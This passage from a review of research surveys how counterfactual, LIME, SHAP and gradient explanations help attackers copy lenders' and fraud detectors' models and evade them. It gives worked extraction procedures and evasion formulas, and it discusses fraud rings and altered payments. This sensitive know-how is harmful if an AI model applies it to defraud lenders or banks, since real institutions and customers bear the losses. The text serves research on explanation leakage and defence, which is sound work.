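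The part of Otto and colleagues' work that best fits real letters concerns attackers who can't choose their queries. Such an attacker has to work out what a given set of decisions implies about everyone else. If a linear model declines two applicants, it must decline anyone on the straight line between them. If it approves someone at 5% utilisation and declines her at 45%, it must also decline her at 60%. With an exact counterfactual, the attacker also knows that the model gives the applicant's decision to everyone closer to her than the counterfactual is. Otto and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently check whether the known decisions already settle a new case. If the model is linear, a fraud ring with a pile of other people's letters could run this check before risking an application.

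When the boundary is curved, an exact counterfactual gives only the boundary's local direction. Dissanayake and Dutta's *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) relates the error in the copy to the number of counterfactuals. If the boundary is smooth and encloses a convex region, each counterfactual under straight-line distance gives a plane tangent to the boundary. Many such planes approximate the region as a many-sided polygon approximates a circle, so the copy steadily improves with more counterfactuals but does not become exact.

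### Gradients of a neural network

Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can copy a certain kind of neural network exactly. The network has d inputs and one layer of h hidden units, and it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0).$$

Here Aᵢ is the list of weights that unit i applies to the inputs, and wᵢ is the weight of the unit. A unit contributes only when Aᵢ · x is positive, so it switches on at a plane in the input space. The h planes divide the space into cells. Within a cell the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. Crossing unit i's plane changes the gradient by plus or minus wᵢAᵢ.

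The attacker picks a random line segment and compares the gradients at its ends and midpoint. She keeps a half in which the gradient changes and continues halving until the remaining segment is so short that it almost certainly crosses only one plane. The difference between the gradients at its ends gives her one unit. After she has found all h units, another 2h output values are enough to determine the signs. The procedure takes on the order of h log h queries. Without gradients, an attacker who sees the network's output value needs at least on the order of dh queries.

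Gradient explanations reduce the number of queries needed by roughly a factor of d. Anyone who can see the output value can estimate a gradient with about d queries by changing each of the d inputs slightly in turn, so one explanation gives this attacker about as much information as d ordinary answers. For a model with 24 inputs, the reduction would be roughly 24-fold, which is useful, but someone with fast access to a prediction service could manage without it. The theorem's comparison does not include attackers who see only "approve" or "decline".

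It also requires the units' weight lists to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the gradients of image classifiers, in 2018 experiments that are now mainly of historical interest. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when it was trained on output values alone. For two larger networks trained on colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients by averaging over nearby inputs, a common way to make such explanations more readable, gave almost no protection.

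These results assume that an attacker can query any point and receive the model's exact output and full gradient. Oksuz and colleagues object to calling this access "black box", a term researchers also use for services that return only a decision. A lender's letter provides nothing like this access. An analyst's LIME values roughly approximate a local gradient, but they describe payments that somebody actually made, and the analyst can't choose points along a line. Many credit and fraud models are built from decision trees, whose output is constant between thresholds, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and reveals nothing.

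### Exact copies of decision trees

Counterfactuals are a better tool against trees. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) assume the attacker can give an oracle an applicant and a box, which is a range of permitted values for each input. The oracle returns the decision on the applicant and a counterfactual inside the box, or reports that the box contains none. The counterfactual must be locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would bring it closer to the applicant while keeping the decision reversed.

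An invented lender approves anyone with at least 5 years of history and at most 30% utilisation. The attacker starts with the box of all applicants, from 0 to 20 years and 0% to 100%, and asks about its centre, 10 years and 50%. The lender declines and returns a counterfactual, the nearest approved applicant, at 10 years and 30%. The attacker cuts the box at 30% utilisation. In the upper part, the centre is also declined and no counterfactual exists, so the lender declines everyone there. In the lower part, the centre (10 years, 15%) is approved and the nearest refusal is just under 5 years, so she cuts there. She queries each of the two new pieces once and finds no counterfactual in either. After five queries, she has a copy that agrees with the lender on every possible applicant.

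The answer "none" contributes most to rebuilding the model because it certifies the decision for an entire box. No finite number of decisions can do that when inputs are continuous, because a small region of approvals could always lie between the tested points. The explanations therefore leak a guarantee that an attacker with decisions alone can't obtain, however many she collects, although she may still get a copy that is good enough for her purposes.

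The same method works on random forests and other combinations of trees, since one large tree can represent them. If the model uses sᵢ different thresholds on input i, the attack can take up to 2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(sₘ + 1) − 1 queries for m inputs. With 24 inputs and two thresholds on each, that is about 565 billion. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method of repeatedly dividing the space has a better worst-case guarantee relative to an attacker who knows the model in advance. Actual models can be much easier to copy. In one of their tests, forests of 100 trees took about 130 queries on average, though with only five inputs.

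A lender's letter might contain a locally optimal counterfactual, but the applicant can't specify a box, and the lender won't certify that nobody in a given range would have received a different decision. An analyst's screen of SHAP values resembles this oracle even less. A prediction service that lets customers limit which inputs may change, and by how much, comes very close to it. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Khouna and colleagues say that the attack also works with the non-optimal counterfactuals that practical services tend to return. They suggest that such a service could limit the rate of requests, restrict the regions that customers may specify, or audit their queries.

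## Experiments on copying a model with the help of explanations

The proofs about rebuilding models assume a service that answers any query exactly. Experiments have instead used ordinary explanation software and assumed an attacker who settles for an imperfect copy. They measure the copy's fidelity on cases that were not used to train either model. Four papers report such experiments on tabular data of the kind lenders use, though only two include credit records.

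### Counterfactuals as extra training data

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, attacked small neural networks trained on three public datasets. The first covers 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users, and the model predicts who will default. The second, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The third, COMPAS, contains records of offenders in Florida, and the model predicts who will reoffend. A program called DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

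The attacker submits each record, receives a decision and a counterfactual, and adds the labelled record and the counterfactual to the surrogate's training data. Because a counterfactual always gets the other decision, each query yields two labelled examples, one from each class. The attacker chooses all the queries in advance, so she could send them in one batch.

| Data and attacker's knowledge | Fidelity with counterfactuals, 100 queries | Fidelity with counterfactuals, 1,000 queries | Fidelity with decisions alone |
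|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default; has similar real records | 97% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |
| Adult; has similar real records | 89% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Adult; knows only how each input is distributed | 86% | 93–94% | – |
| Adult; knows only the range of each input | 82% | 84–86% | – |
| COMPAS; has similar real records | 87–89% | 92–94% | 71% or 85% (1,192 queries) |

An attacker who had no real records and knew only how each input was distributed reached about 93% fidelity on the Adult dataset with 1,000 queries. Making up records at random within the permitted ranges worked much less well. Knowing the target's architecture made almost no difference. Fidelity rose when the service returned several different counterfactuals for each query.

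The last column probably overstates how much counterfactuals help. On the credit card data, the copy trained on decisions alone predicted the true outcome for 77.86% of people, almost exactly the share of cardholders in that dataset who did not default. It had probably learned to answer "no default" for everyone, which would agree with the target about 89% of the time. Nearly 5,000 labels should be enough to train a better copy. On COMPAS, the decisions-only copy had a fidelity of 71% with the target's own architecture and 85% with the best of several others, so the baseline depended heavily on how the attacker trained it.

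Aïvodji and colleagues note that ordinary extraction suffers when one class is rare, whereas counterfactuals balance the training data automatically. An attacker could also correct the imbalance without explanations, by giving the rare class more weight. They don't report how well an attacker would do with decisions alone and the same 100 or 1,000 queries, so the table doesn't show how much the explanations add to the leakage. Still, 97% after 100 queries on the credit card data is a real improvement on 89%, and reweighting can't make 100 random decisions very informative about the boundary.

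Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found a flaw in this attack that the invented scorecard can illustrate. The lender declines the applicant with 6 years of history, 2 recent applications and 45% utilisation, and the counterfactual lowers utilisation to 5%. A surrogate trained on those two points will tend to put its boundary about halfway between them, near 25%. It will then wrongly approve similar applicants with utilisation between 6% and 25%. DualCF submits the counterfactual as a new query and asks for its counterfactual, which is 6% in whole percentage points. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the approval at 5% and the refusal at 6%.

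Two of the five datasets in the DualCF experiments concern credit. Give Me Some Credit has ten inputs and records whether a borrower got into financial distress within two years. HELOC records whether people repaid a home equity line of credit, and Wang and colleagues kept its ten most important inputs. The targets and surrogates were again small neural networks, and the attacker had real records from the same source. On average over 100 runs, DualCF or a variant that also kept the original queries gave the most faithful copies with few queries. The advantage shrank as queries increased, because an attacker with enough decisions can train a good surrogate without explanations.

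On this evidence, counterfactuals mainly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, and even the size of that reduction is uncertain. DualCF makes two requests for each starting record, and the charts appear to count starting records, which would give it twice as many requests as its rivals. The rival attacks that used only decisions picked their queries at random or as far apart as possible. Neither tried the obvious alternative of finding the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between an approved record and a declined one.

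With few queries, counterfactuals chosen by straight-line distance produced better copies on the real datasets than those chosen by the sum of the absolute changes. This would be expected for linear models, because the straight-line kind reveals the boundary's direction, while the other kind may change only one input. Wang and colleagues also suspect that explanations that change only a few inputs are poorly suited to the attack.

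### LIME and SHAP as a guide to the next query

A feature attribution contains no new labelled example, but an attacker can use it to decide which record to submit to the model next. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) did this with LIME and SHAP in *AUTOLYCUS*.

AUTOLYCUS relies on how LIME explains tabular data. LIME normally sorts each numerical input into ranges, whose ends are called bin edges, and gives a weight to the range, as in "utilisation above 40%: −0.3". The attack starts from a few known records and submits one. It takes the three inputs that the explanation ranks highest and creates new records by moving one of them just past a bin edge. It queues these records and submits them in turn until it runs out of queries. It also limits the number of records from each class, so that a common outcome can't use up the queries. Finally, the attacker trains a surrogate on all the records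 and their labels.

Suppose the scorecard lender declines an attacker with 8 years of history, 2 recent applications and 45% utilisation, and LIME's bin edges for utilisation are 10%, 25% and 40%. The explanation mentions "utilisation above 40%", so she tries 39%. The lender declines again, and LIME now gives the range as 25% to 40%, so she tries 24%. The lender declines that too, but approves her at 9%. After three attempts, she knows that the boundary, which is actually at 15%, lies between 9% and 24%.

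SHAP gives no bin edges, so the attack uses SHAP's ranking to choose an input and then moves its value up or down by a fixed amount. Oksuz and colleagues call this semi-blind, and they compensated by giving the SHAP attacker five known records per class, compared with one for the LIME attacker. They assumed that both attackers knew the type of model and the permitted range of each input.

The six datasets used to test AUTOLYCUS covered irises, crops, breast tumours, mushrooms, nursery-school applications and incomes (the Adult dataset), but not credit or fraud. On Adult, the SHAP version copied a logistic regression with 99.8% fidelity after 1,000 queries, whereas an older attack that solves equations had needed 1,485. It copied a decision tree on the same data with 93.7% fidelity after 1,000 queries, whereas an older attack that traces every path through the tree had needed 18,323. These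 comparisons overstate the advantage of AUTOLYCUS, because the older attacks produced exact copies.

The comparisons also can't show how much the explanations contributed, because AUTOLYCUS changed the search method as well. Some of its success came from the starting records. On the breast tumour data, the five known records per class were sometimes enough to train a fairly good copy before the attacker made any queries. On the mushroom data, querying with SHAP produced a copy hardly better than one trained on the starting records alone, except when the target was a logistic regression.

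One test suggested that the ranking might not matter much. Against a logistic regression on Adult, an attacker who varied only the top-ranked input never exceeded 77% fidelity, while varying the top five raised this to 95%. Covering enough inputs clearly helped, but the result does not show whether choosing inputs by the explanation worked better than choosing them at random.

### Separating the ranking from the bin edges

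*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the AUTOLYCUS attack by removing one piece of the explanation at a time and keeping the rest of the attack fixed. This comes closer than the earlier experiments to measuring the leakage that explanations add.

Magara and colleagues used five of the AUTOLYCUS datasets and replaced the iris dataset with one of handwritten digits. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a naive Bayes classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a random forest, which made 30 pairs of dataset and model. The attacker had 1,000 queries, or 100 on the small breast tumour dataset. For the main comparisons, they split the data in ten different ways, retrained the target each time and averaged the results over the surrogates they trained. According to them, the AUTOLYCUS experiments had reported the surrogate that agreed best with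 the target on the test cases, which makes an attack look better than it is.

The first test replaced the inputs that SHAP ranked highest with inputs chosen at random. This should lower fidelity if the ranking helps, but on average it did not. Choosing by SHAP instead of at random changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. For LIME, the change was −0.64 points, with an interval from −2.53 to +1.18.

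Some individual pairs were far from this average. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking added 9.8 points against a decision tree and 6.9 against a random forest, but subtracted 11.2 against a logistic regression. An attacker might therefore gain from the ranking on a particular model, but the experiments give no way to tell in advance whether she would.

The bin edges did help. This test compared two versions of the attack that varied the same inputs, one moving each value one unit past LIME's bin edge and the other moving it one unit from where it was. The edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average (interval 2.70 to 11.14), and by as much as 40.9 points for a logistic regression that chose among 17 crops. The scorecard example shows why. An attacker who lowers utilisation from 45% one point at a time needs 30 steps to reach the first approval, at 15%, but only three with LIME's edges.

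By default, LIME puts these edges at the quartiles of the background data, so they contain no information about the model. In the scorecard example, edges of 10%, 25% and 40% mean that a quarter of the people in the lender's background data have utilisation of 10% or less, half have 25% or less, and three quarters have 40% or less. The edges would not change if the lender doubled the weight on utilisation or moved the cut-off. They help the attacker only because they spread her queries over the values that real people have.

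Anyone with similar records can calculate quartiles, so Magara and colleagues compared LIME's edges with edges the attacker had computed from a tenth of the dataset, held out from both the target's training and the final test. Across the 12 pairs in which LIME's edges had clearly helped, they were worse than the attacker's by an average of 0.71 points, with an interval for the difference from −1.51 to +0.01. The attacker didn't need many records. On the crop data, edges computed from one record per crop gave the logistic regression attack a gain of 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for LIME's edges. One record per digit worked less well on the digit data, giving 12.9 of the available 18.6 points.

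LIME can also place its edges by fitting small decision trees to the labels, which makes the edges depend on outcomes. The attacker reproduced these too, using the labels the target had returned for two starting records per class. In the seven pairs where such edges helped, the attacker's edges did between 2.7 points better and 3.7 points worse than the service's.

The attacker's own edges were a worse substitute for the service's when her data lacked many of the classes. With records for only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges were better in all eight pairs tested, by 5.41 points on average. Her own edges still added 20.4 points over using none. Most of her loss came from having fewer kinds of starting record. A credit model usually has two classes, so a similar case might be a fraud ring whose members have all been declined, or a lender whose customers are very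 unlike the people in public datasets. Magara and colleagues tested neither, but in both cases the attacker could learn something new from the lender's quartiles.

### What withholding the bin edges achieves

A service could keep LIME's weights and remove its bin edges. This works well against AUTOLYCUS on some targets. For the logistic regression on the crop data, the copy's fidelity fell from 80.4% to 39.5%. Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, an attack that requests no explanations and is therefore unaffected by the change.

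CUTPURSE first mixes and alters its starting records to produce varied queries. It then takes pairs of records that received different decisions and runs a binary search between them, with eight queries per pair. It uses the remaining queries for an AUTOLYCUS-style search that chooses inputs at random and uses the attacker's own bin edges. CUTPURSE reached 91.6% against the logistic regression on the crop data.

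| Attack | What it uses from the explanation | Average fidelity, all 30 pairs | Average fidelity, Adult only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, no bin edges | Nothing | 68.8% | 79.5% |
| AUTOLYCUS, bin edges withheld | Ranking | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and bin edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Random inputs, attacker's own bin edges | Nothing | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| CUTPURSE | Nothing | 80.1% | 84.3% |

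In the table, the leakage added by explanations depends on which attacker without explanations is used for comparison. Explanations seem to add 7.5 points if that attacker ignores her own records when deciding where to query, but they add nothing if she uses those records to compute bin edges. The second comparison is fairer, because an attacker who has the records would presumably use them.

Of these datasets, Adult is the most like a loan application, with inputs such as occupation, education and working hours. On Adult, the full explanation added less than one point, even compared with the attacker who ignored her own records. Only 3 of the dataset's 11 inputs are numerical, and bin edges have no real meaning for categories such as occupation. CUTPURSE was also weaker on purely categorical data, where it scored 2.5 points lower than AUTOLYCUS on average.

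Withholding the edges may still slow down an attacker with very few queries. With a budget of 100, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than AUTOLYCUS even without LIME's edges, because it can spend up to 55 queries on finding varied records and searching for boundaries. In Magara and colleagues' examples, CUTPURSE overtook AUTOLYCUS within 250 queries. An attacker could skip the extra steps and use only her own edges. On the breast tumour data, where the budget was 100, this worked as well as using the service's edges on the one model where edges had clearly helped.

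### How far the result reaches

CUTPURSE is good evidence against the claim that AUTOLYCUS succeeds because explanations reveal the model, but much weaker evidence that LIME and SHAP values are harmless. This is because AUTOLYCUS uses SHAP only to choose which inputs to vary and ignores the sizes of the values. On the scorecard, the sizes in two reports were enough to recover every weight without any search.

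The attacks without explanations weren't the strongest available either. The services in these experiments returned the probability of each class along with the decision. For a logistic regression with 30 inputs, 31 well-chosen queries would in principle be enough to recover the model if the service didn't round the probabilities. CUTPURSE used the probabilities only to filter some of its queries, and it reached 78% fidelity on such a model after 100 queries. The experiments therefore compare only one way of using explanations with one way of attacking without them.

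Magara and colleagues also gave the attacker a surrogate of the same type as the target and records from the same source. They tested no neural networks and used no credit or fraud data. A bank's fraud model may use hundreds of inputs whose meaning outsiders don't know, and an attacker would struggle to collect even the starting records.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to counterfactuals. A counterfactual depends on where the model's boundary lies, and an attacker without counterfactuals can learn that only by making more queries, however many customer records they have. On the scorecard, it took six decisions to find the point that one counterfactual provided, and CUTPURSE allows eight for each boundary search. At that rate, 1,000 counterfactuals would provide as much information as roughly 6,000 to 8,000 decisions, or more if they also reveal the boundary's direction. This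 estimate is rough, and neither Aïvodji and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran the comparison that would check it. In their later review, Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity, which would provide that comparison.

They add that high fidelity on ordinary cases can hide mistakes in rare ones. Most applicants to a lender may be easy to classify, so a copy could agree with the model on 95% of them and still be unreliable close to the cut-off. That might not matter to a competitor, but it would matter to someone planning to change an application just enough to get it approved.

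### What a query costs in lending

An attacker who wants to query a lender's model a thousand times has to submit a thousand applications. One person can't do this, because the invented scorecard deducts 15 points for each recent application. Someone with 20 years of history, no card debt and no recent applications starts at 700, and 13 applications bring her down to 505, below the cut-off. From later refusals she would mostly learn that she had applied too often.

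A fraud ring could spread the queries over many identities. Aïvodji and colleagues raise this possibility for online services, where an attacker can open accounts under different names and pool the answers. Their attack suits a ring because no query depends on an earlier answer. But a loan application needs a real or convincingly invented person with a credit history, and a ring with a thousand such identities would probably make more money by borrowing under them than by using them to query the model.

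AUTOLYCUS and CUTPURSE fit lending even less well. Both require the attacker to submit a particular record, such as someone with 8 years of history and exactly 39% utilisation, and then the same person with 24%. Lenders normally take credit histories from a credit bureau, so an applicant can't type in a different figure. She can more easily alter what she reports about herself, such as her income or employer, although the lender may check that.

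The most plausible attacker in lending may be a loan broker who already has a hundred clients' letters. If the letters contained full counterfactuals, the credit card experiment suggests that they could support a useful copy. That experiment gave the attacker more information than a broker would have, though, because it explained favourable predictions as well as unfavourable ones. Lenders send explanations to the applicants they decline and don't tell approved applicants what would have led to a refusal. DualCF depends on explanations of favourable predictions, which Wang and colleagues concede are uncommon.

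A visitor to a prequalification page can enter some details and learn whether the lender would probably approve her, typically without a formal application or any effect on her credit score. If the page lets her change her stated income and try again, she can find a threshold among 64 possible values in six attempts, without an explanation or a copy of the model. However, the page may use a simpler model than the final decision does, and if the lender looks up her credit record at this stage, she still cannot choose most of the inputs.

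Only a vendor's scoring service resembles the conditions of the experiments, because its customers can submit as many invented people as they like. If the vendor charged a dollar per case, 1,000 queries would cost $1,000, far less than collecting years of repayment records. Wang and colleagues assume that such services charge by the query and watch for abnormal traffic, so an attacker has reason to limit the number of queries. But a lender that sends thousands of genuine cases a month could probably add a few hundred invented ones without attracting attention.

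Using an explanation to save queries helps such a customer little, but it would help a declined applicant far more. The usual American decline letter contains no counterfactual, but a counterfactual in a European letter could save the applicant from several more applications.

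## Experiments on evading fraud and credit models

Attackers often copy a model so that they can search the copy for inputs that the original will misclassify. They can also search the original directly, changing a payment or an application until the model accepts it. Most research on evasion uses images, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing. An attacker can change much less in a payment or a loan application, and an explanation helps only if it identifies something the attacker can change.

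### What a fraudster can change

Someone with a stolen card can choose the amount, time and merchant of a payment, but can't change the card's brand or the owner's earlier purchases. Fraud models rely heavily on inputs that combine many past payments. Suppose a model blocks any payment of more than five times the card's recent average. It would allow a €300 payment if the owner usually spends €100, but block it if the owner usually spends €40. A thief who tries both cards without knowing their histories sees opposite decisions on the same payment and learns little from either.

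Other inputs describe the shop's payment terminal. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, give the example of the average number of frauds on a terminal in recent days, which customers and fraudsters normally don't know. They add that an attacker may lose a stolen card with each failed attempt, because the bank may block it. An approved payment doesn't show that the card is safe to use again, since an investigator may review the payment later and block the card. The bank also keeps updating its model as customers' habits change, so the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

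The altered record must also make sense. A payment can't have a negative amount, and a 22-year-old can't have 20 years of employment. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) lists seven properties of an attack that nobody notices. For example, it leaves unchangeable facts alone, uses only possible values and keeps related fields consistent. Anyone can judge whether a picture looks altered, but for most tables this takes an expert in the field, as *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) points out.

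### Avoiding the fields that people check

A loan officer may read an application that the model has approved, so a dishonest applicant has to get past both. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, reasoned that the officer would check income carefully and hardly look at the number of pets. If the model gives any weight to pets, the applicant should lie about those. Their attack looks for the change r to an application x that minimises

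$$g(r) = L(x + r,\, t) + \lambda\,\lVert v \odot r \rVert.$$

L is large when the model's output is far from the desired decision t. The second term multiplies each field's change by v, the attention a reviewer gives that field, and measures the size of the result. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

For a linear score, the least noticeable way to gain a given number of points is to change each field in proportion to wᵢ/vᵢ², where wᵢ is the field's weight in the model and vᵢ is the attention the reviewer pays to it. If two fields have the same weight but one gets half the attention, the attacker changes that one four times as much. She needs to know both the weights and the reviewer's attention, but she can learn only about the weights from a feature attribution.

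Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks trained on four public credit datasets, using 250 test applications from each. It changed the decision for 86% of applications in the credit card default data and for 94% to 97% in the other three datasets. DeepFool, an image attack that does not account for attention, succeeded almost every time. The new attack's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's, but 20% to 60% smaller when weighted by attention.

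No loan officer looked at any of these applications. The researchers used each field's correlation with the loan outcome to estimate how much attention an officer would pay to it, and then scored the attack by the same measure it was minimising. The attack could change any numerical field to any value within the range seen in the data. The attacker used no explanation but had the whole dataset and full access to the model, including its gradients, so the experiment can't show what an explanation would add.

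*Feature Importance Guided Attack* rejects Ballet and colleagues' view that an attacker should change only the less important fields. Part of the disagreement is about the word "important", which can mean important to the reviewer or to the model. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, separate the two meanings. Their attack avoids fields that staff check and, among the rest, prefers those that matter most to the model. An attacker could learn which fields those are from an explanation, but Cartella and colleagues assumed that she could judge this well enough without one.

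Cartella and colleagues ran their main experiment on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applications with 20 fields each. The target was a boosted-tree model that rejected anyone with a risk score above 0.192, and the attacks started from 82 risky applications that it had correctly rejected. The researchers assumed that staff would check ten of the fields. They also ruled out changes to four fields, such as age and credit history, which may partly overlap with those ten.

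Three attacks designed for images failed at first because they stopped once the score fell below 0.5, and the model still rejects applications that score just under that. With the correct cut-off, all three succeeded on every application, though up to 87% of the values they produced were impossible. Ruling out impossible values and changes to forbidden fields did not lower the success rate. When one attack was set to prefer unchecked fields, it altered fewer than three checked fields per application, down from about seven.

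In one case, changing the status of the applicant's checking account alone lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. The model used the new value without verifying it, but a bank that held the account could have looked up the actual status.

Cartella and colleagues also tried the method on a fraud system in use, which they don't identify. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions with the help of a surrogate and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 without human review, a success rate of 13.6%. With so few transactions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%.

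This is better evidence about real systems than any of the laboratory results, and it shows how far an attack's success rate can fall when the attacker can't test it on the target. But Cartella and colleagues don't report how many transactions would have passed after random changes to the same fields. They also assume the attacker has the training data, which few outsiders could obtain. The attacker received no explanation from the system.

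### Learning from blocked payments

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions. Labelled payment data is hard to get. Some attacks required malware on the victim's device to read past payments, which is much harder than stealing a card. Attacks borrowed from image research make many test queries before the real attempt, but every query a fraudster makes is itself an attempted fraud.

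They also think that card fraudsters needn't worry about human reviewers, who see only the few payments that the system flags as most suspicious. This contradicts Ballet and colleagues less than it seems to, because a loan officer may read every application above a certain size, while a bank processes far too many card payments to review each one.

In a simulation by Lunghi and colleagues, the attacker saw fixed facts about the card, chose other details such as the amount, and learned only whether the payment went through. A reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, made the choices. The fraud model was either a random forest or a neural network, each combined with a rule that refused extreme values. For comparison, they also simulated an attacker who imitated genuine payments and needed a sample of them.

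| Data and model | Inputs outside the attacker's control | Success over first 300 attempts | Success over first 4,000 attempts | Success by imitating genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, random forest | None | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated payments, random forest | Card and terminal histories, which she can't see | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated payments, neural network | Card and terminal histories, which she can't see | 80% | 97% | 33% |
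| Real payments, random forest | Three quarters, most of which she can't see | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real payments, neural network | Three quarters, most of which she can't see | 88% | 96% | 26% |

Attacks quickly evaded the neural networks. The random forest on simulated payments was much harder to evade when the attacker controlled only the payment's own details. She succeeded in 28% of 4,000 attempts, although the forest alone missed 18% of ordinary frauds in the test data. The bank would have refused about 2,900 attempts, and if it blocked the card each time, she would have lost as many cards.

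The result on real payments is harder to interpret. The dataset's publishers had anonymised it by replacing nearly all the original inputs with mixtures of them, so Lunghi and colleagues picked at random which of the resulting inputs the attacker controlled. A real thief might control fewer useful inputs or more. The simulated attacker also got instant feedback from a model that never changed, whereas the 2023 paper describes delays and updates. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack isn't ready for real systems, partly because it doesn't handle categories or limits on how often someone can pay.

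Neither attacker used explanations, but the table suggests where they might help. When the attacker controlled every input to the random forest, her success rate rose from 15% over the first 300 attempts to 75% over 4,000. She spent many of the early attempts finding out what the model would accept, and an explanation of each refusal might have reduced the number she needed. When she couldn't control the histories, thousands of attempts raised her success rate by only four percentage points. An explanation might reveal something that trial and error had missed, but it wouldn't let her control the card's history.

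### Attacks that carry over to another model

An attacker who practises on a surrogate needs the changes that fool it to fool the real model too. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested this on the same anonymised payments, 492 of which were fraudulent out of 284,807. They first attacked a logistic regression with full access to it. For a linear model with weights w, where a higher score means more suspicion, their attack on a fraudulent payment x is

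$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w).$$

The attack moves every input by the same amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score. With ε at 2.2, the share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of 36 successful examples then tested on a random forest, 34 evaded it as well.

The two models were trained on the same data, which makes this kind of transfer easier. Fok and colleagues don't compare the attack with random changes of the same size, so some of the 34 may have succeeded only because they were unlike the payments the forest was trained on. They also report that the forest originally caught 95% of frauds, but their table of its decisions shows that it caught all of them.

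A bigger problem is that the changes may be impossible to make. In the one printed example, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53, which any fraudster could arrange. But 28 other inputs also change by 2.2, and each is a mixture of original inputs that the publishers kept secret, so nobody can say what a fraudster would have to do to produce that combination, or whether it is possible.

Fok and colleagues also used no explanation, but an explanation could have replaced access to the model in this attack. The formula depends only on the sign of each weight, which two full SHAP reports would reveal. An attacker with her own labelled payments could fit a logistic regression to them and probably get most of the signs right. The explanation would help an attacker without such data much more.

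The success rates in these studies aren't comparable. Ballet and colleagues reported 94% against a model the attacker knew completely, while Cartella and colleagues reported 13.6% against a live system they could attack only through a surrogate. Oksuz and colleagues, whose review covers privacy attacks and model copying, also decline to rank results that measure different kinds of harm.

### Attacks guided by explanations

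The experiments that do use explanations come from outside finance. *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses feature attributions to guide existing evasion attacks, so the same attack can be run with and without them and the results compared. The code Amich published runs on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. But an attacker can change any pixel in a photograph, so a gain there is weak evidence that explanations would help someone who controls only three fields of a payment.

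*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) uses handwritten digits and CuckooTrace, a set of yes-or-no records of what computer programs did, for detecting malicious software. The CuckooTrace records are closer to a fraud model's data than the digits are. LIME and SHAP identify the features that support the model's current answer, and the attack changes those while leaving alone the features that already count against that answer.

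With this guidance, the attacks lowered the models' accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. They also changed the useful features more often. On CuckooTrace, the guided attacks fooled almost every model completely, probably because changing a yes-or-no feature once removes its whole contribution. The attacks still changed the wrong features in a few cases, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate and unstable explanations.

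This experiment comes closest to measuring how much explanations add to leakage in evasion attacks, but the result may not apply to payments. Fraud models also use yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the buyer's name and address match the card's. A thief who learns that a mismatch raised the score still doesn't know the right address. The gain also wouldn't count as leakage if the attacker had computed the explanations from her own queries.

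*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) compares an attack guided by SHAP with one guided by gradients. The SHAP attack caused more errors on three of four image datasets, for example 73% against 52% on animal faces, but fewer on the fourth, with 89% against 98%. Both attackers had full access to the model, so the comparison can't show what someone without that access would gain from an explanation. The researchers set the strength of each attack by eye, so that the altered pictures looked about equally normal.

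They suggest that SHAP does better where gradients carry little information, which could matter for fraud models built from decision trees. But Cartella and colleagues fooled a tree-based model every time without SHAP, using the model's scores or decisions.

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) make a general argument about neural networks in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*. They call explanations that highlight the most relevant inputs a side channel, an unintended source of information for attackers. An attacker who sees only a score has to vary the inputs to find out which ones change it. If a fraud model has 24 inputs and the explanation names the three that mattered most, the attacker can start with those.

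This seems plausible, but in the CUTPURSE experiments on copying models, SHAP's ranking of inputs was on average no better than a random choice. Evasion could turn out differently, because an evader needs to cross the model's decision boundary only once, near a payment she already has, while a copy has to match the model everywhere. A ranking that describes one payment well may be more useful for evasion, provided it ranks highly something she can change.

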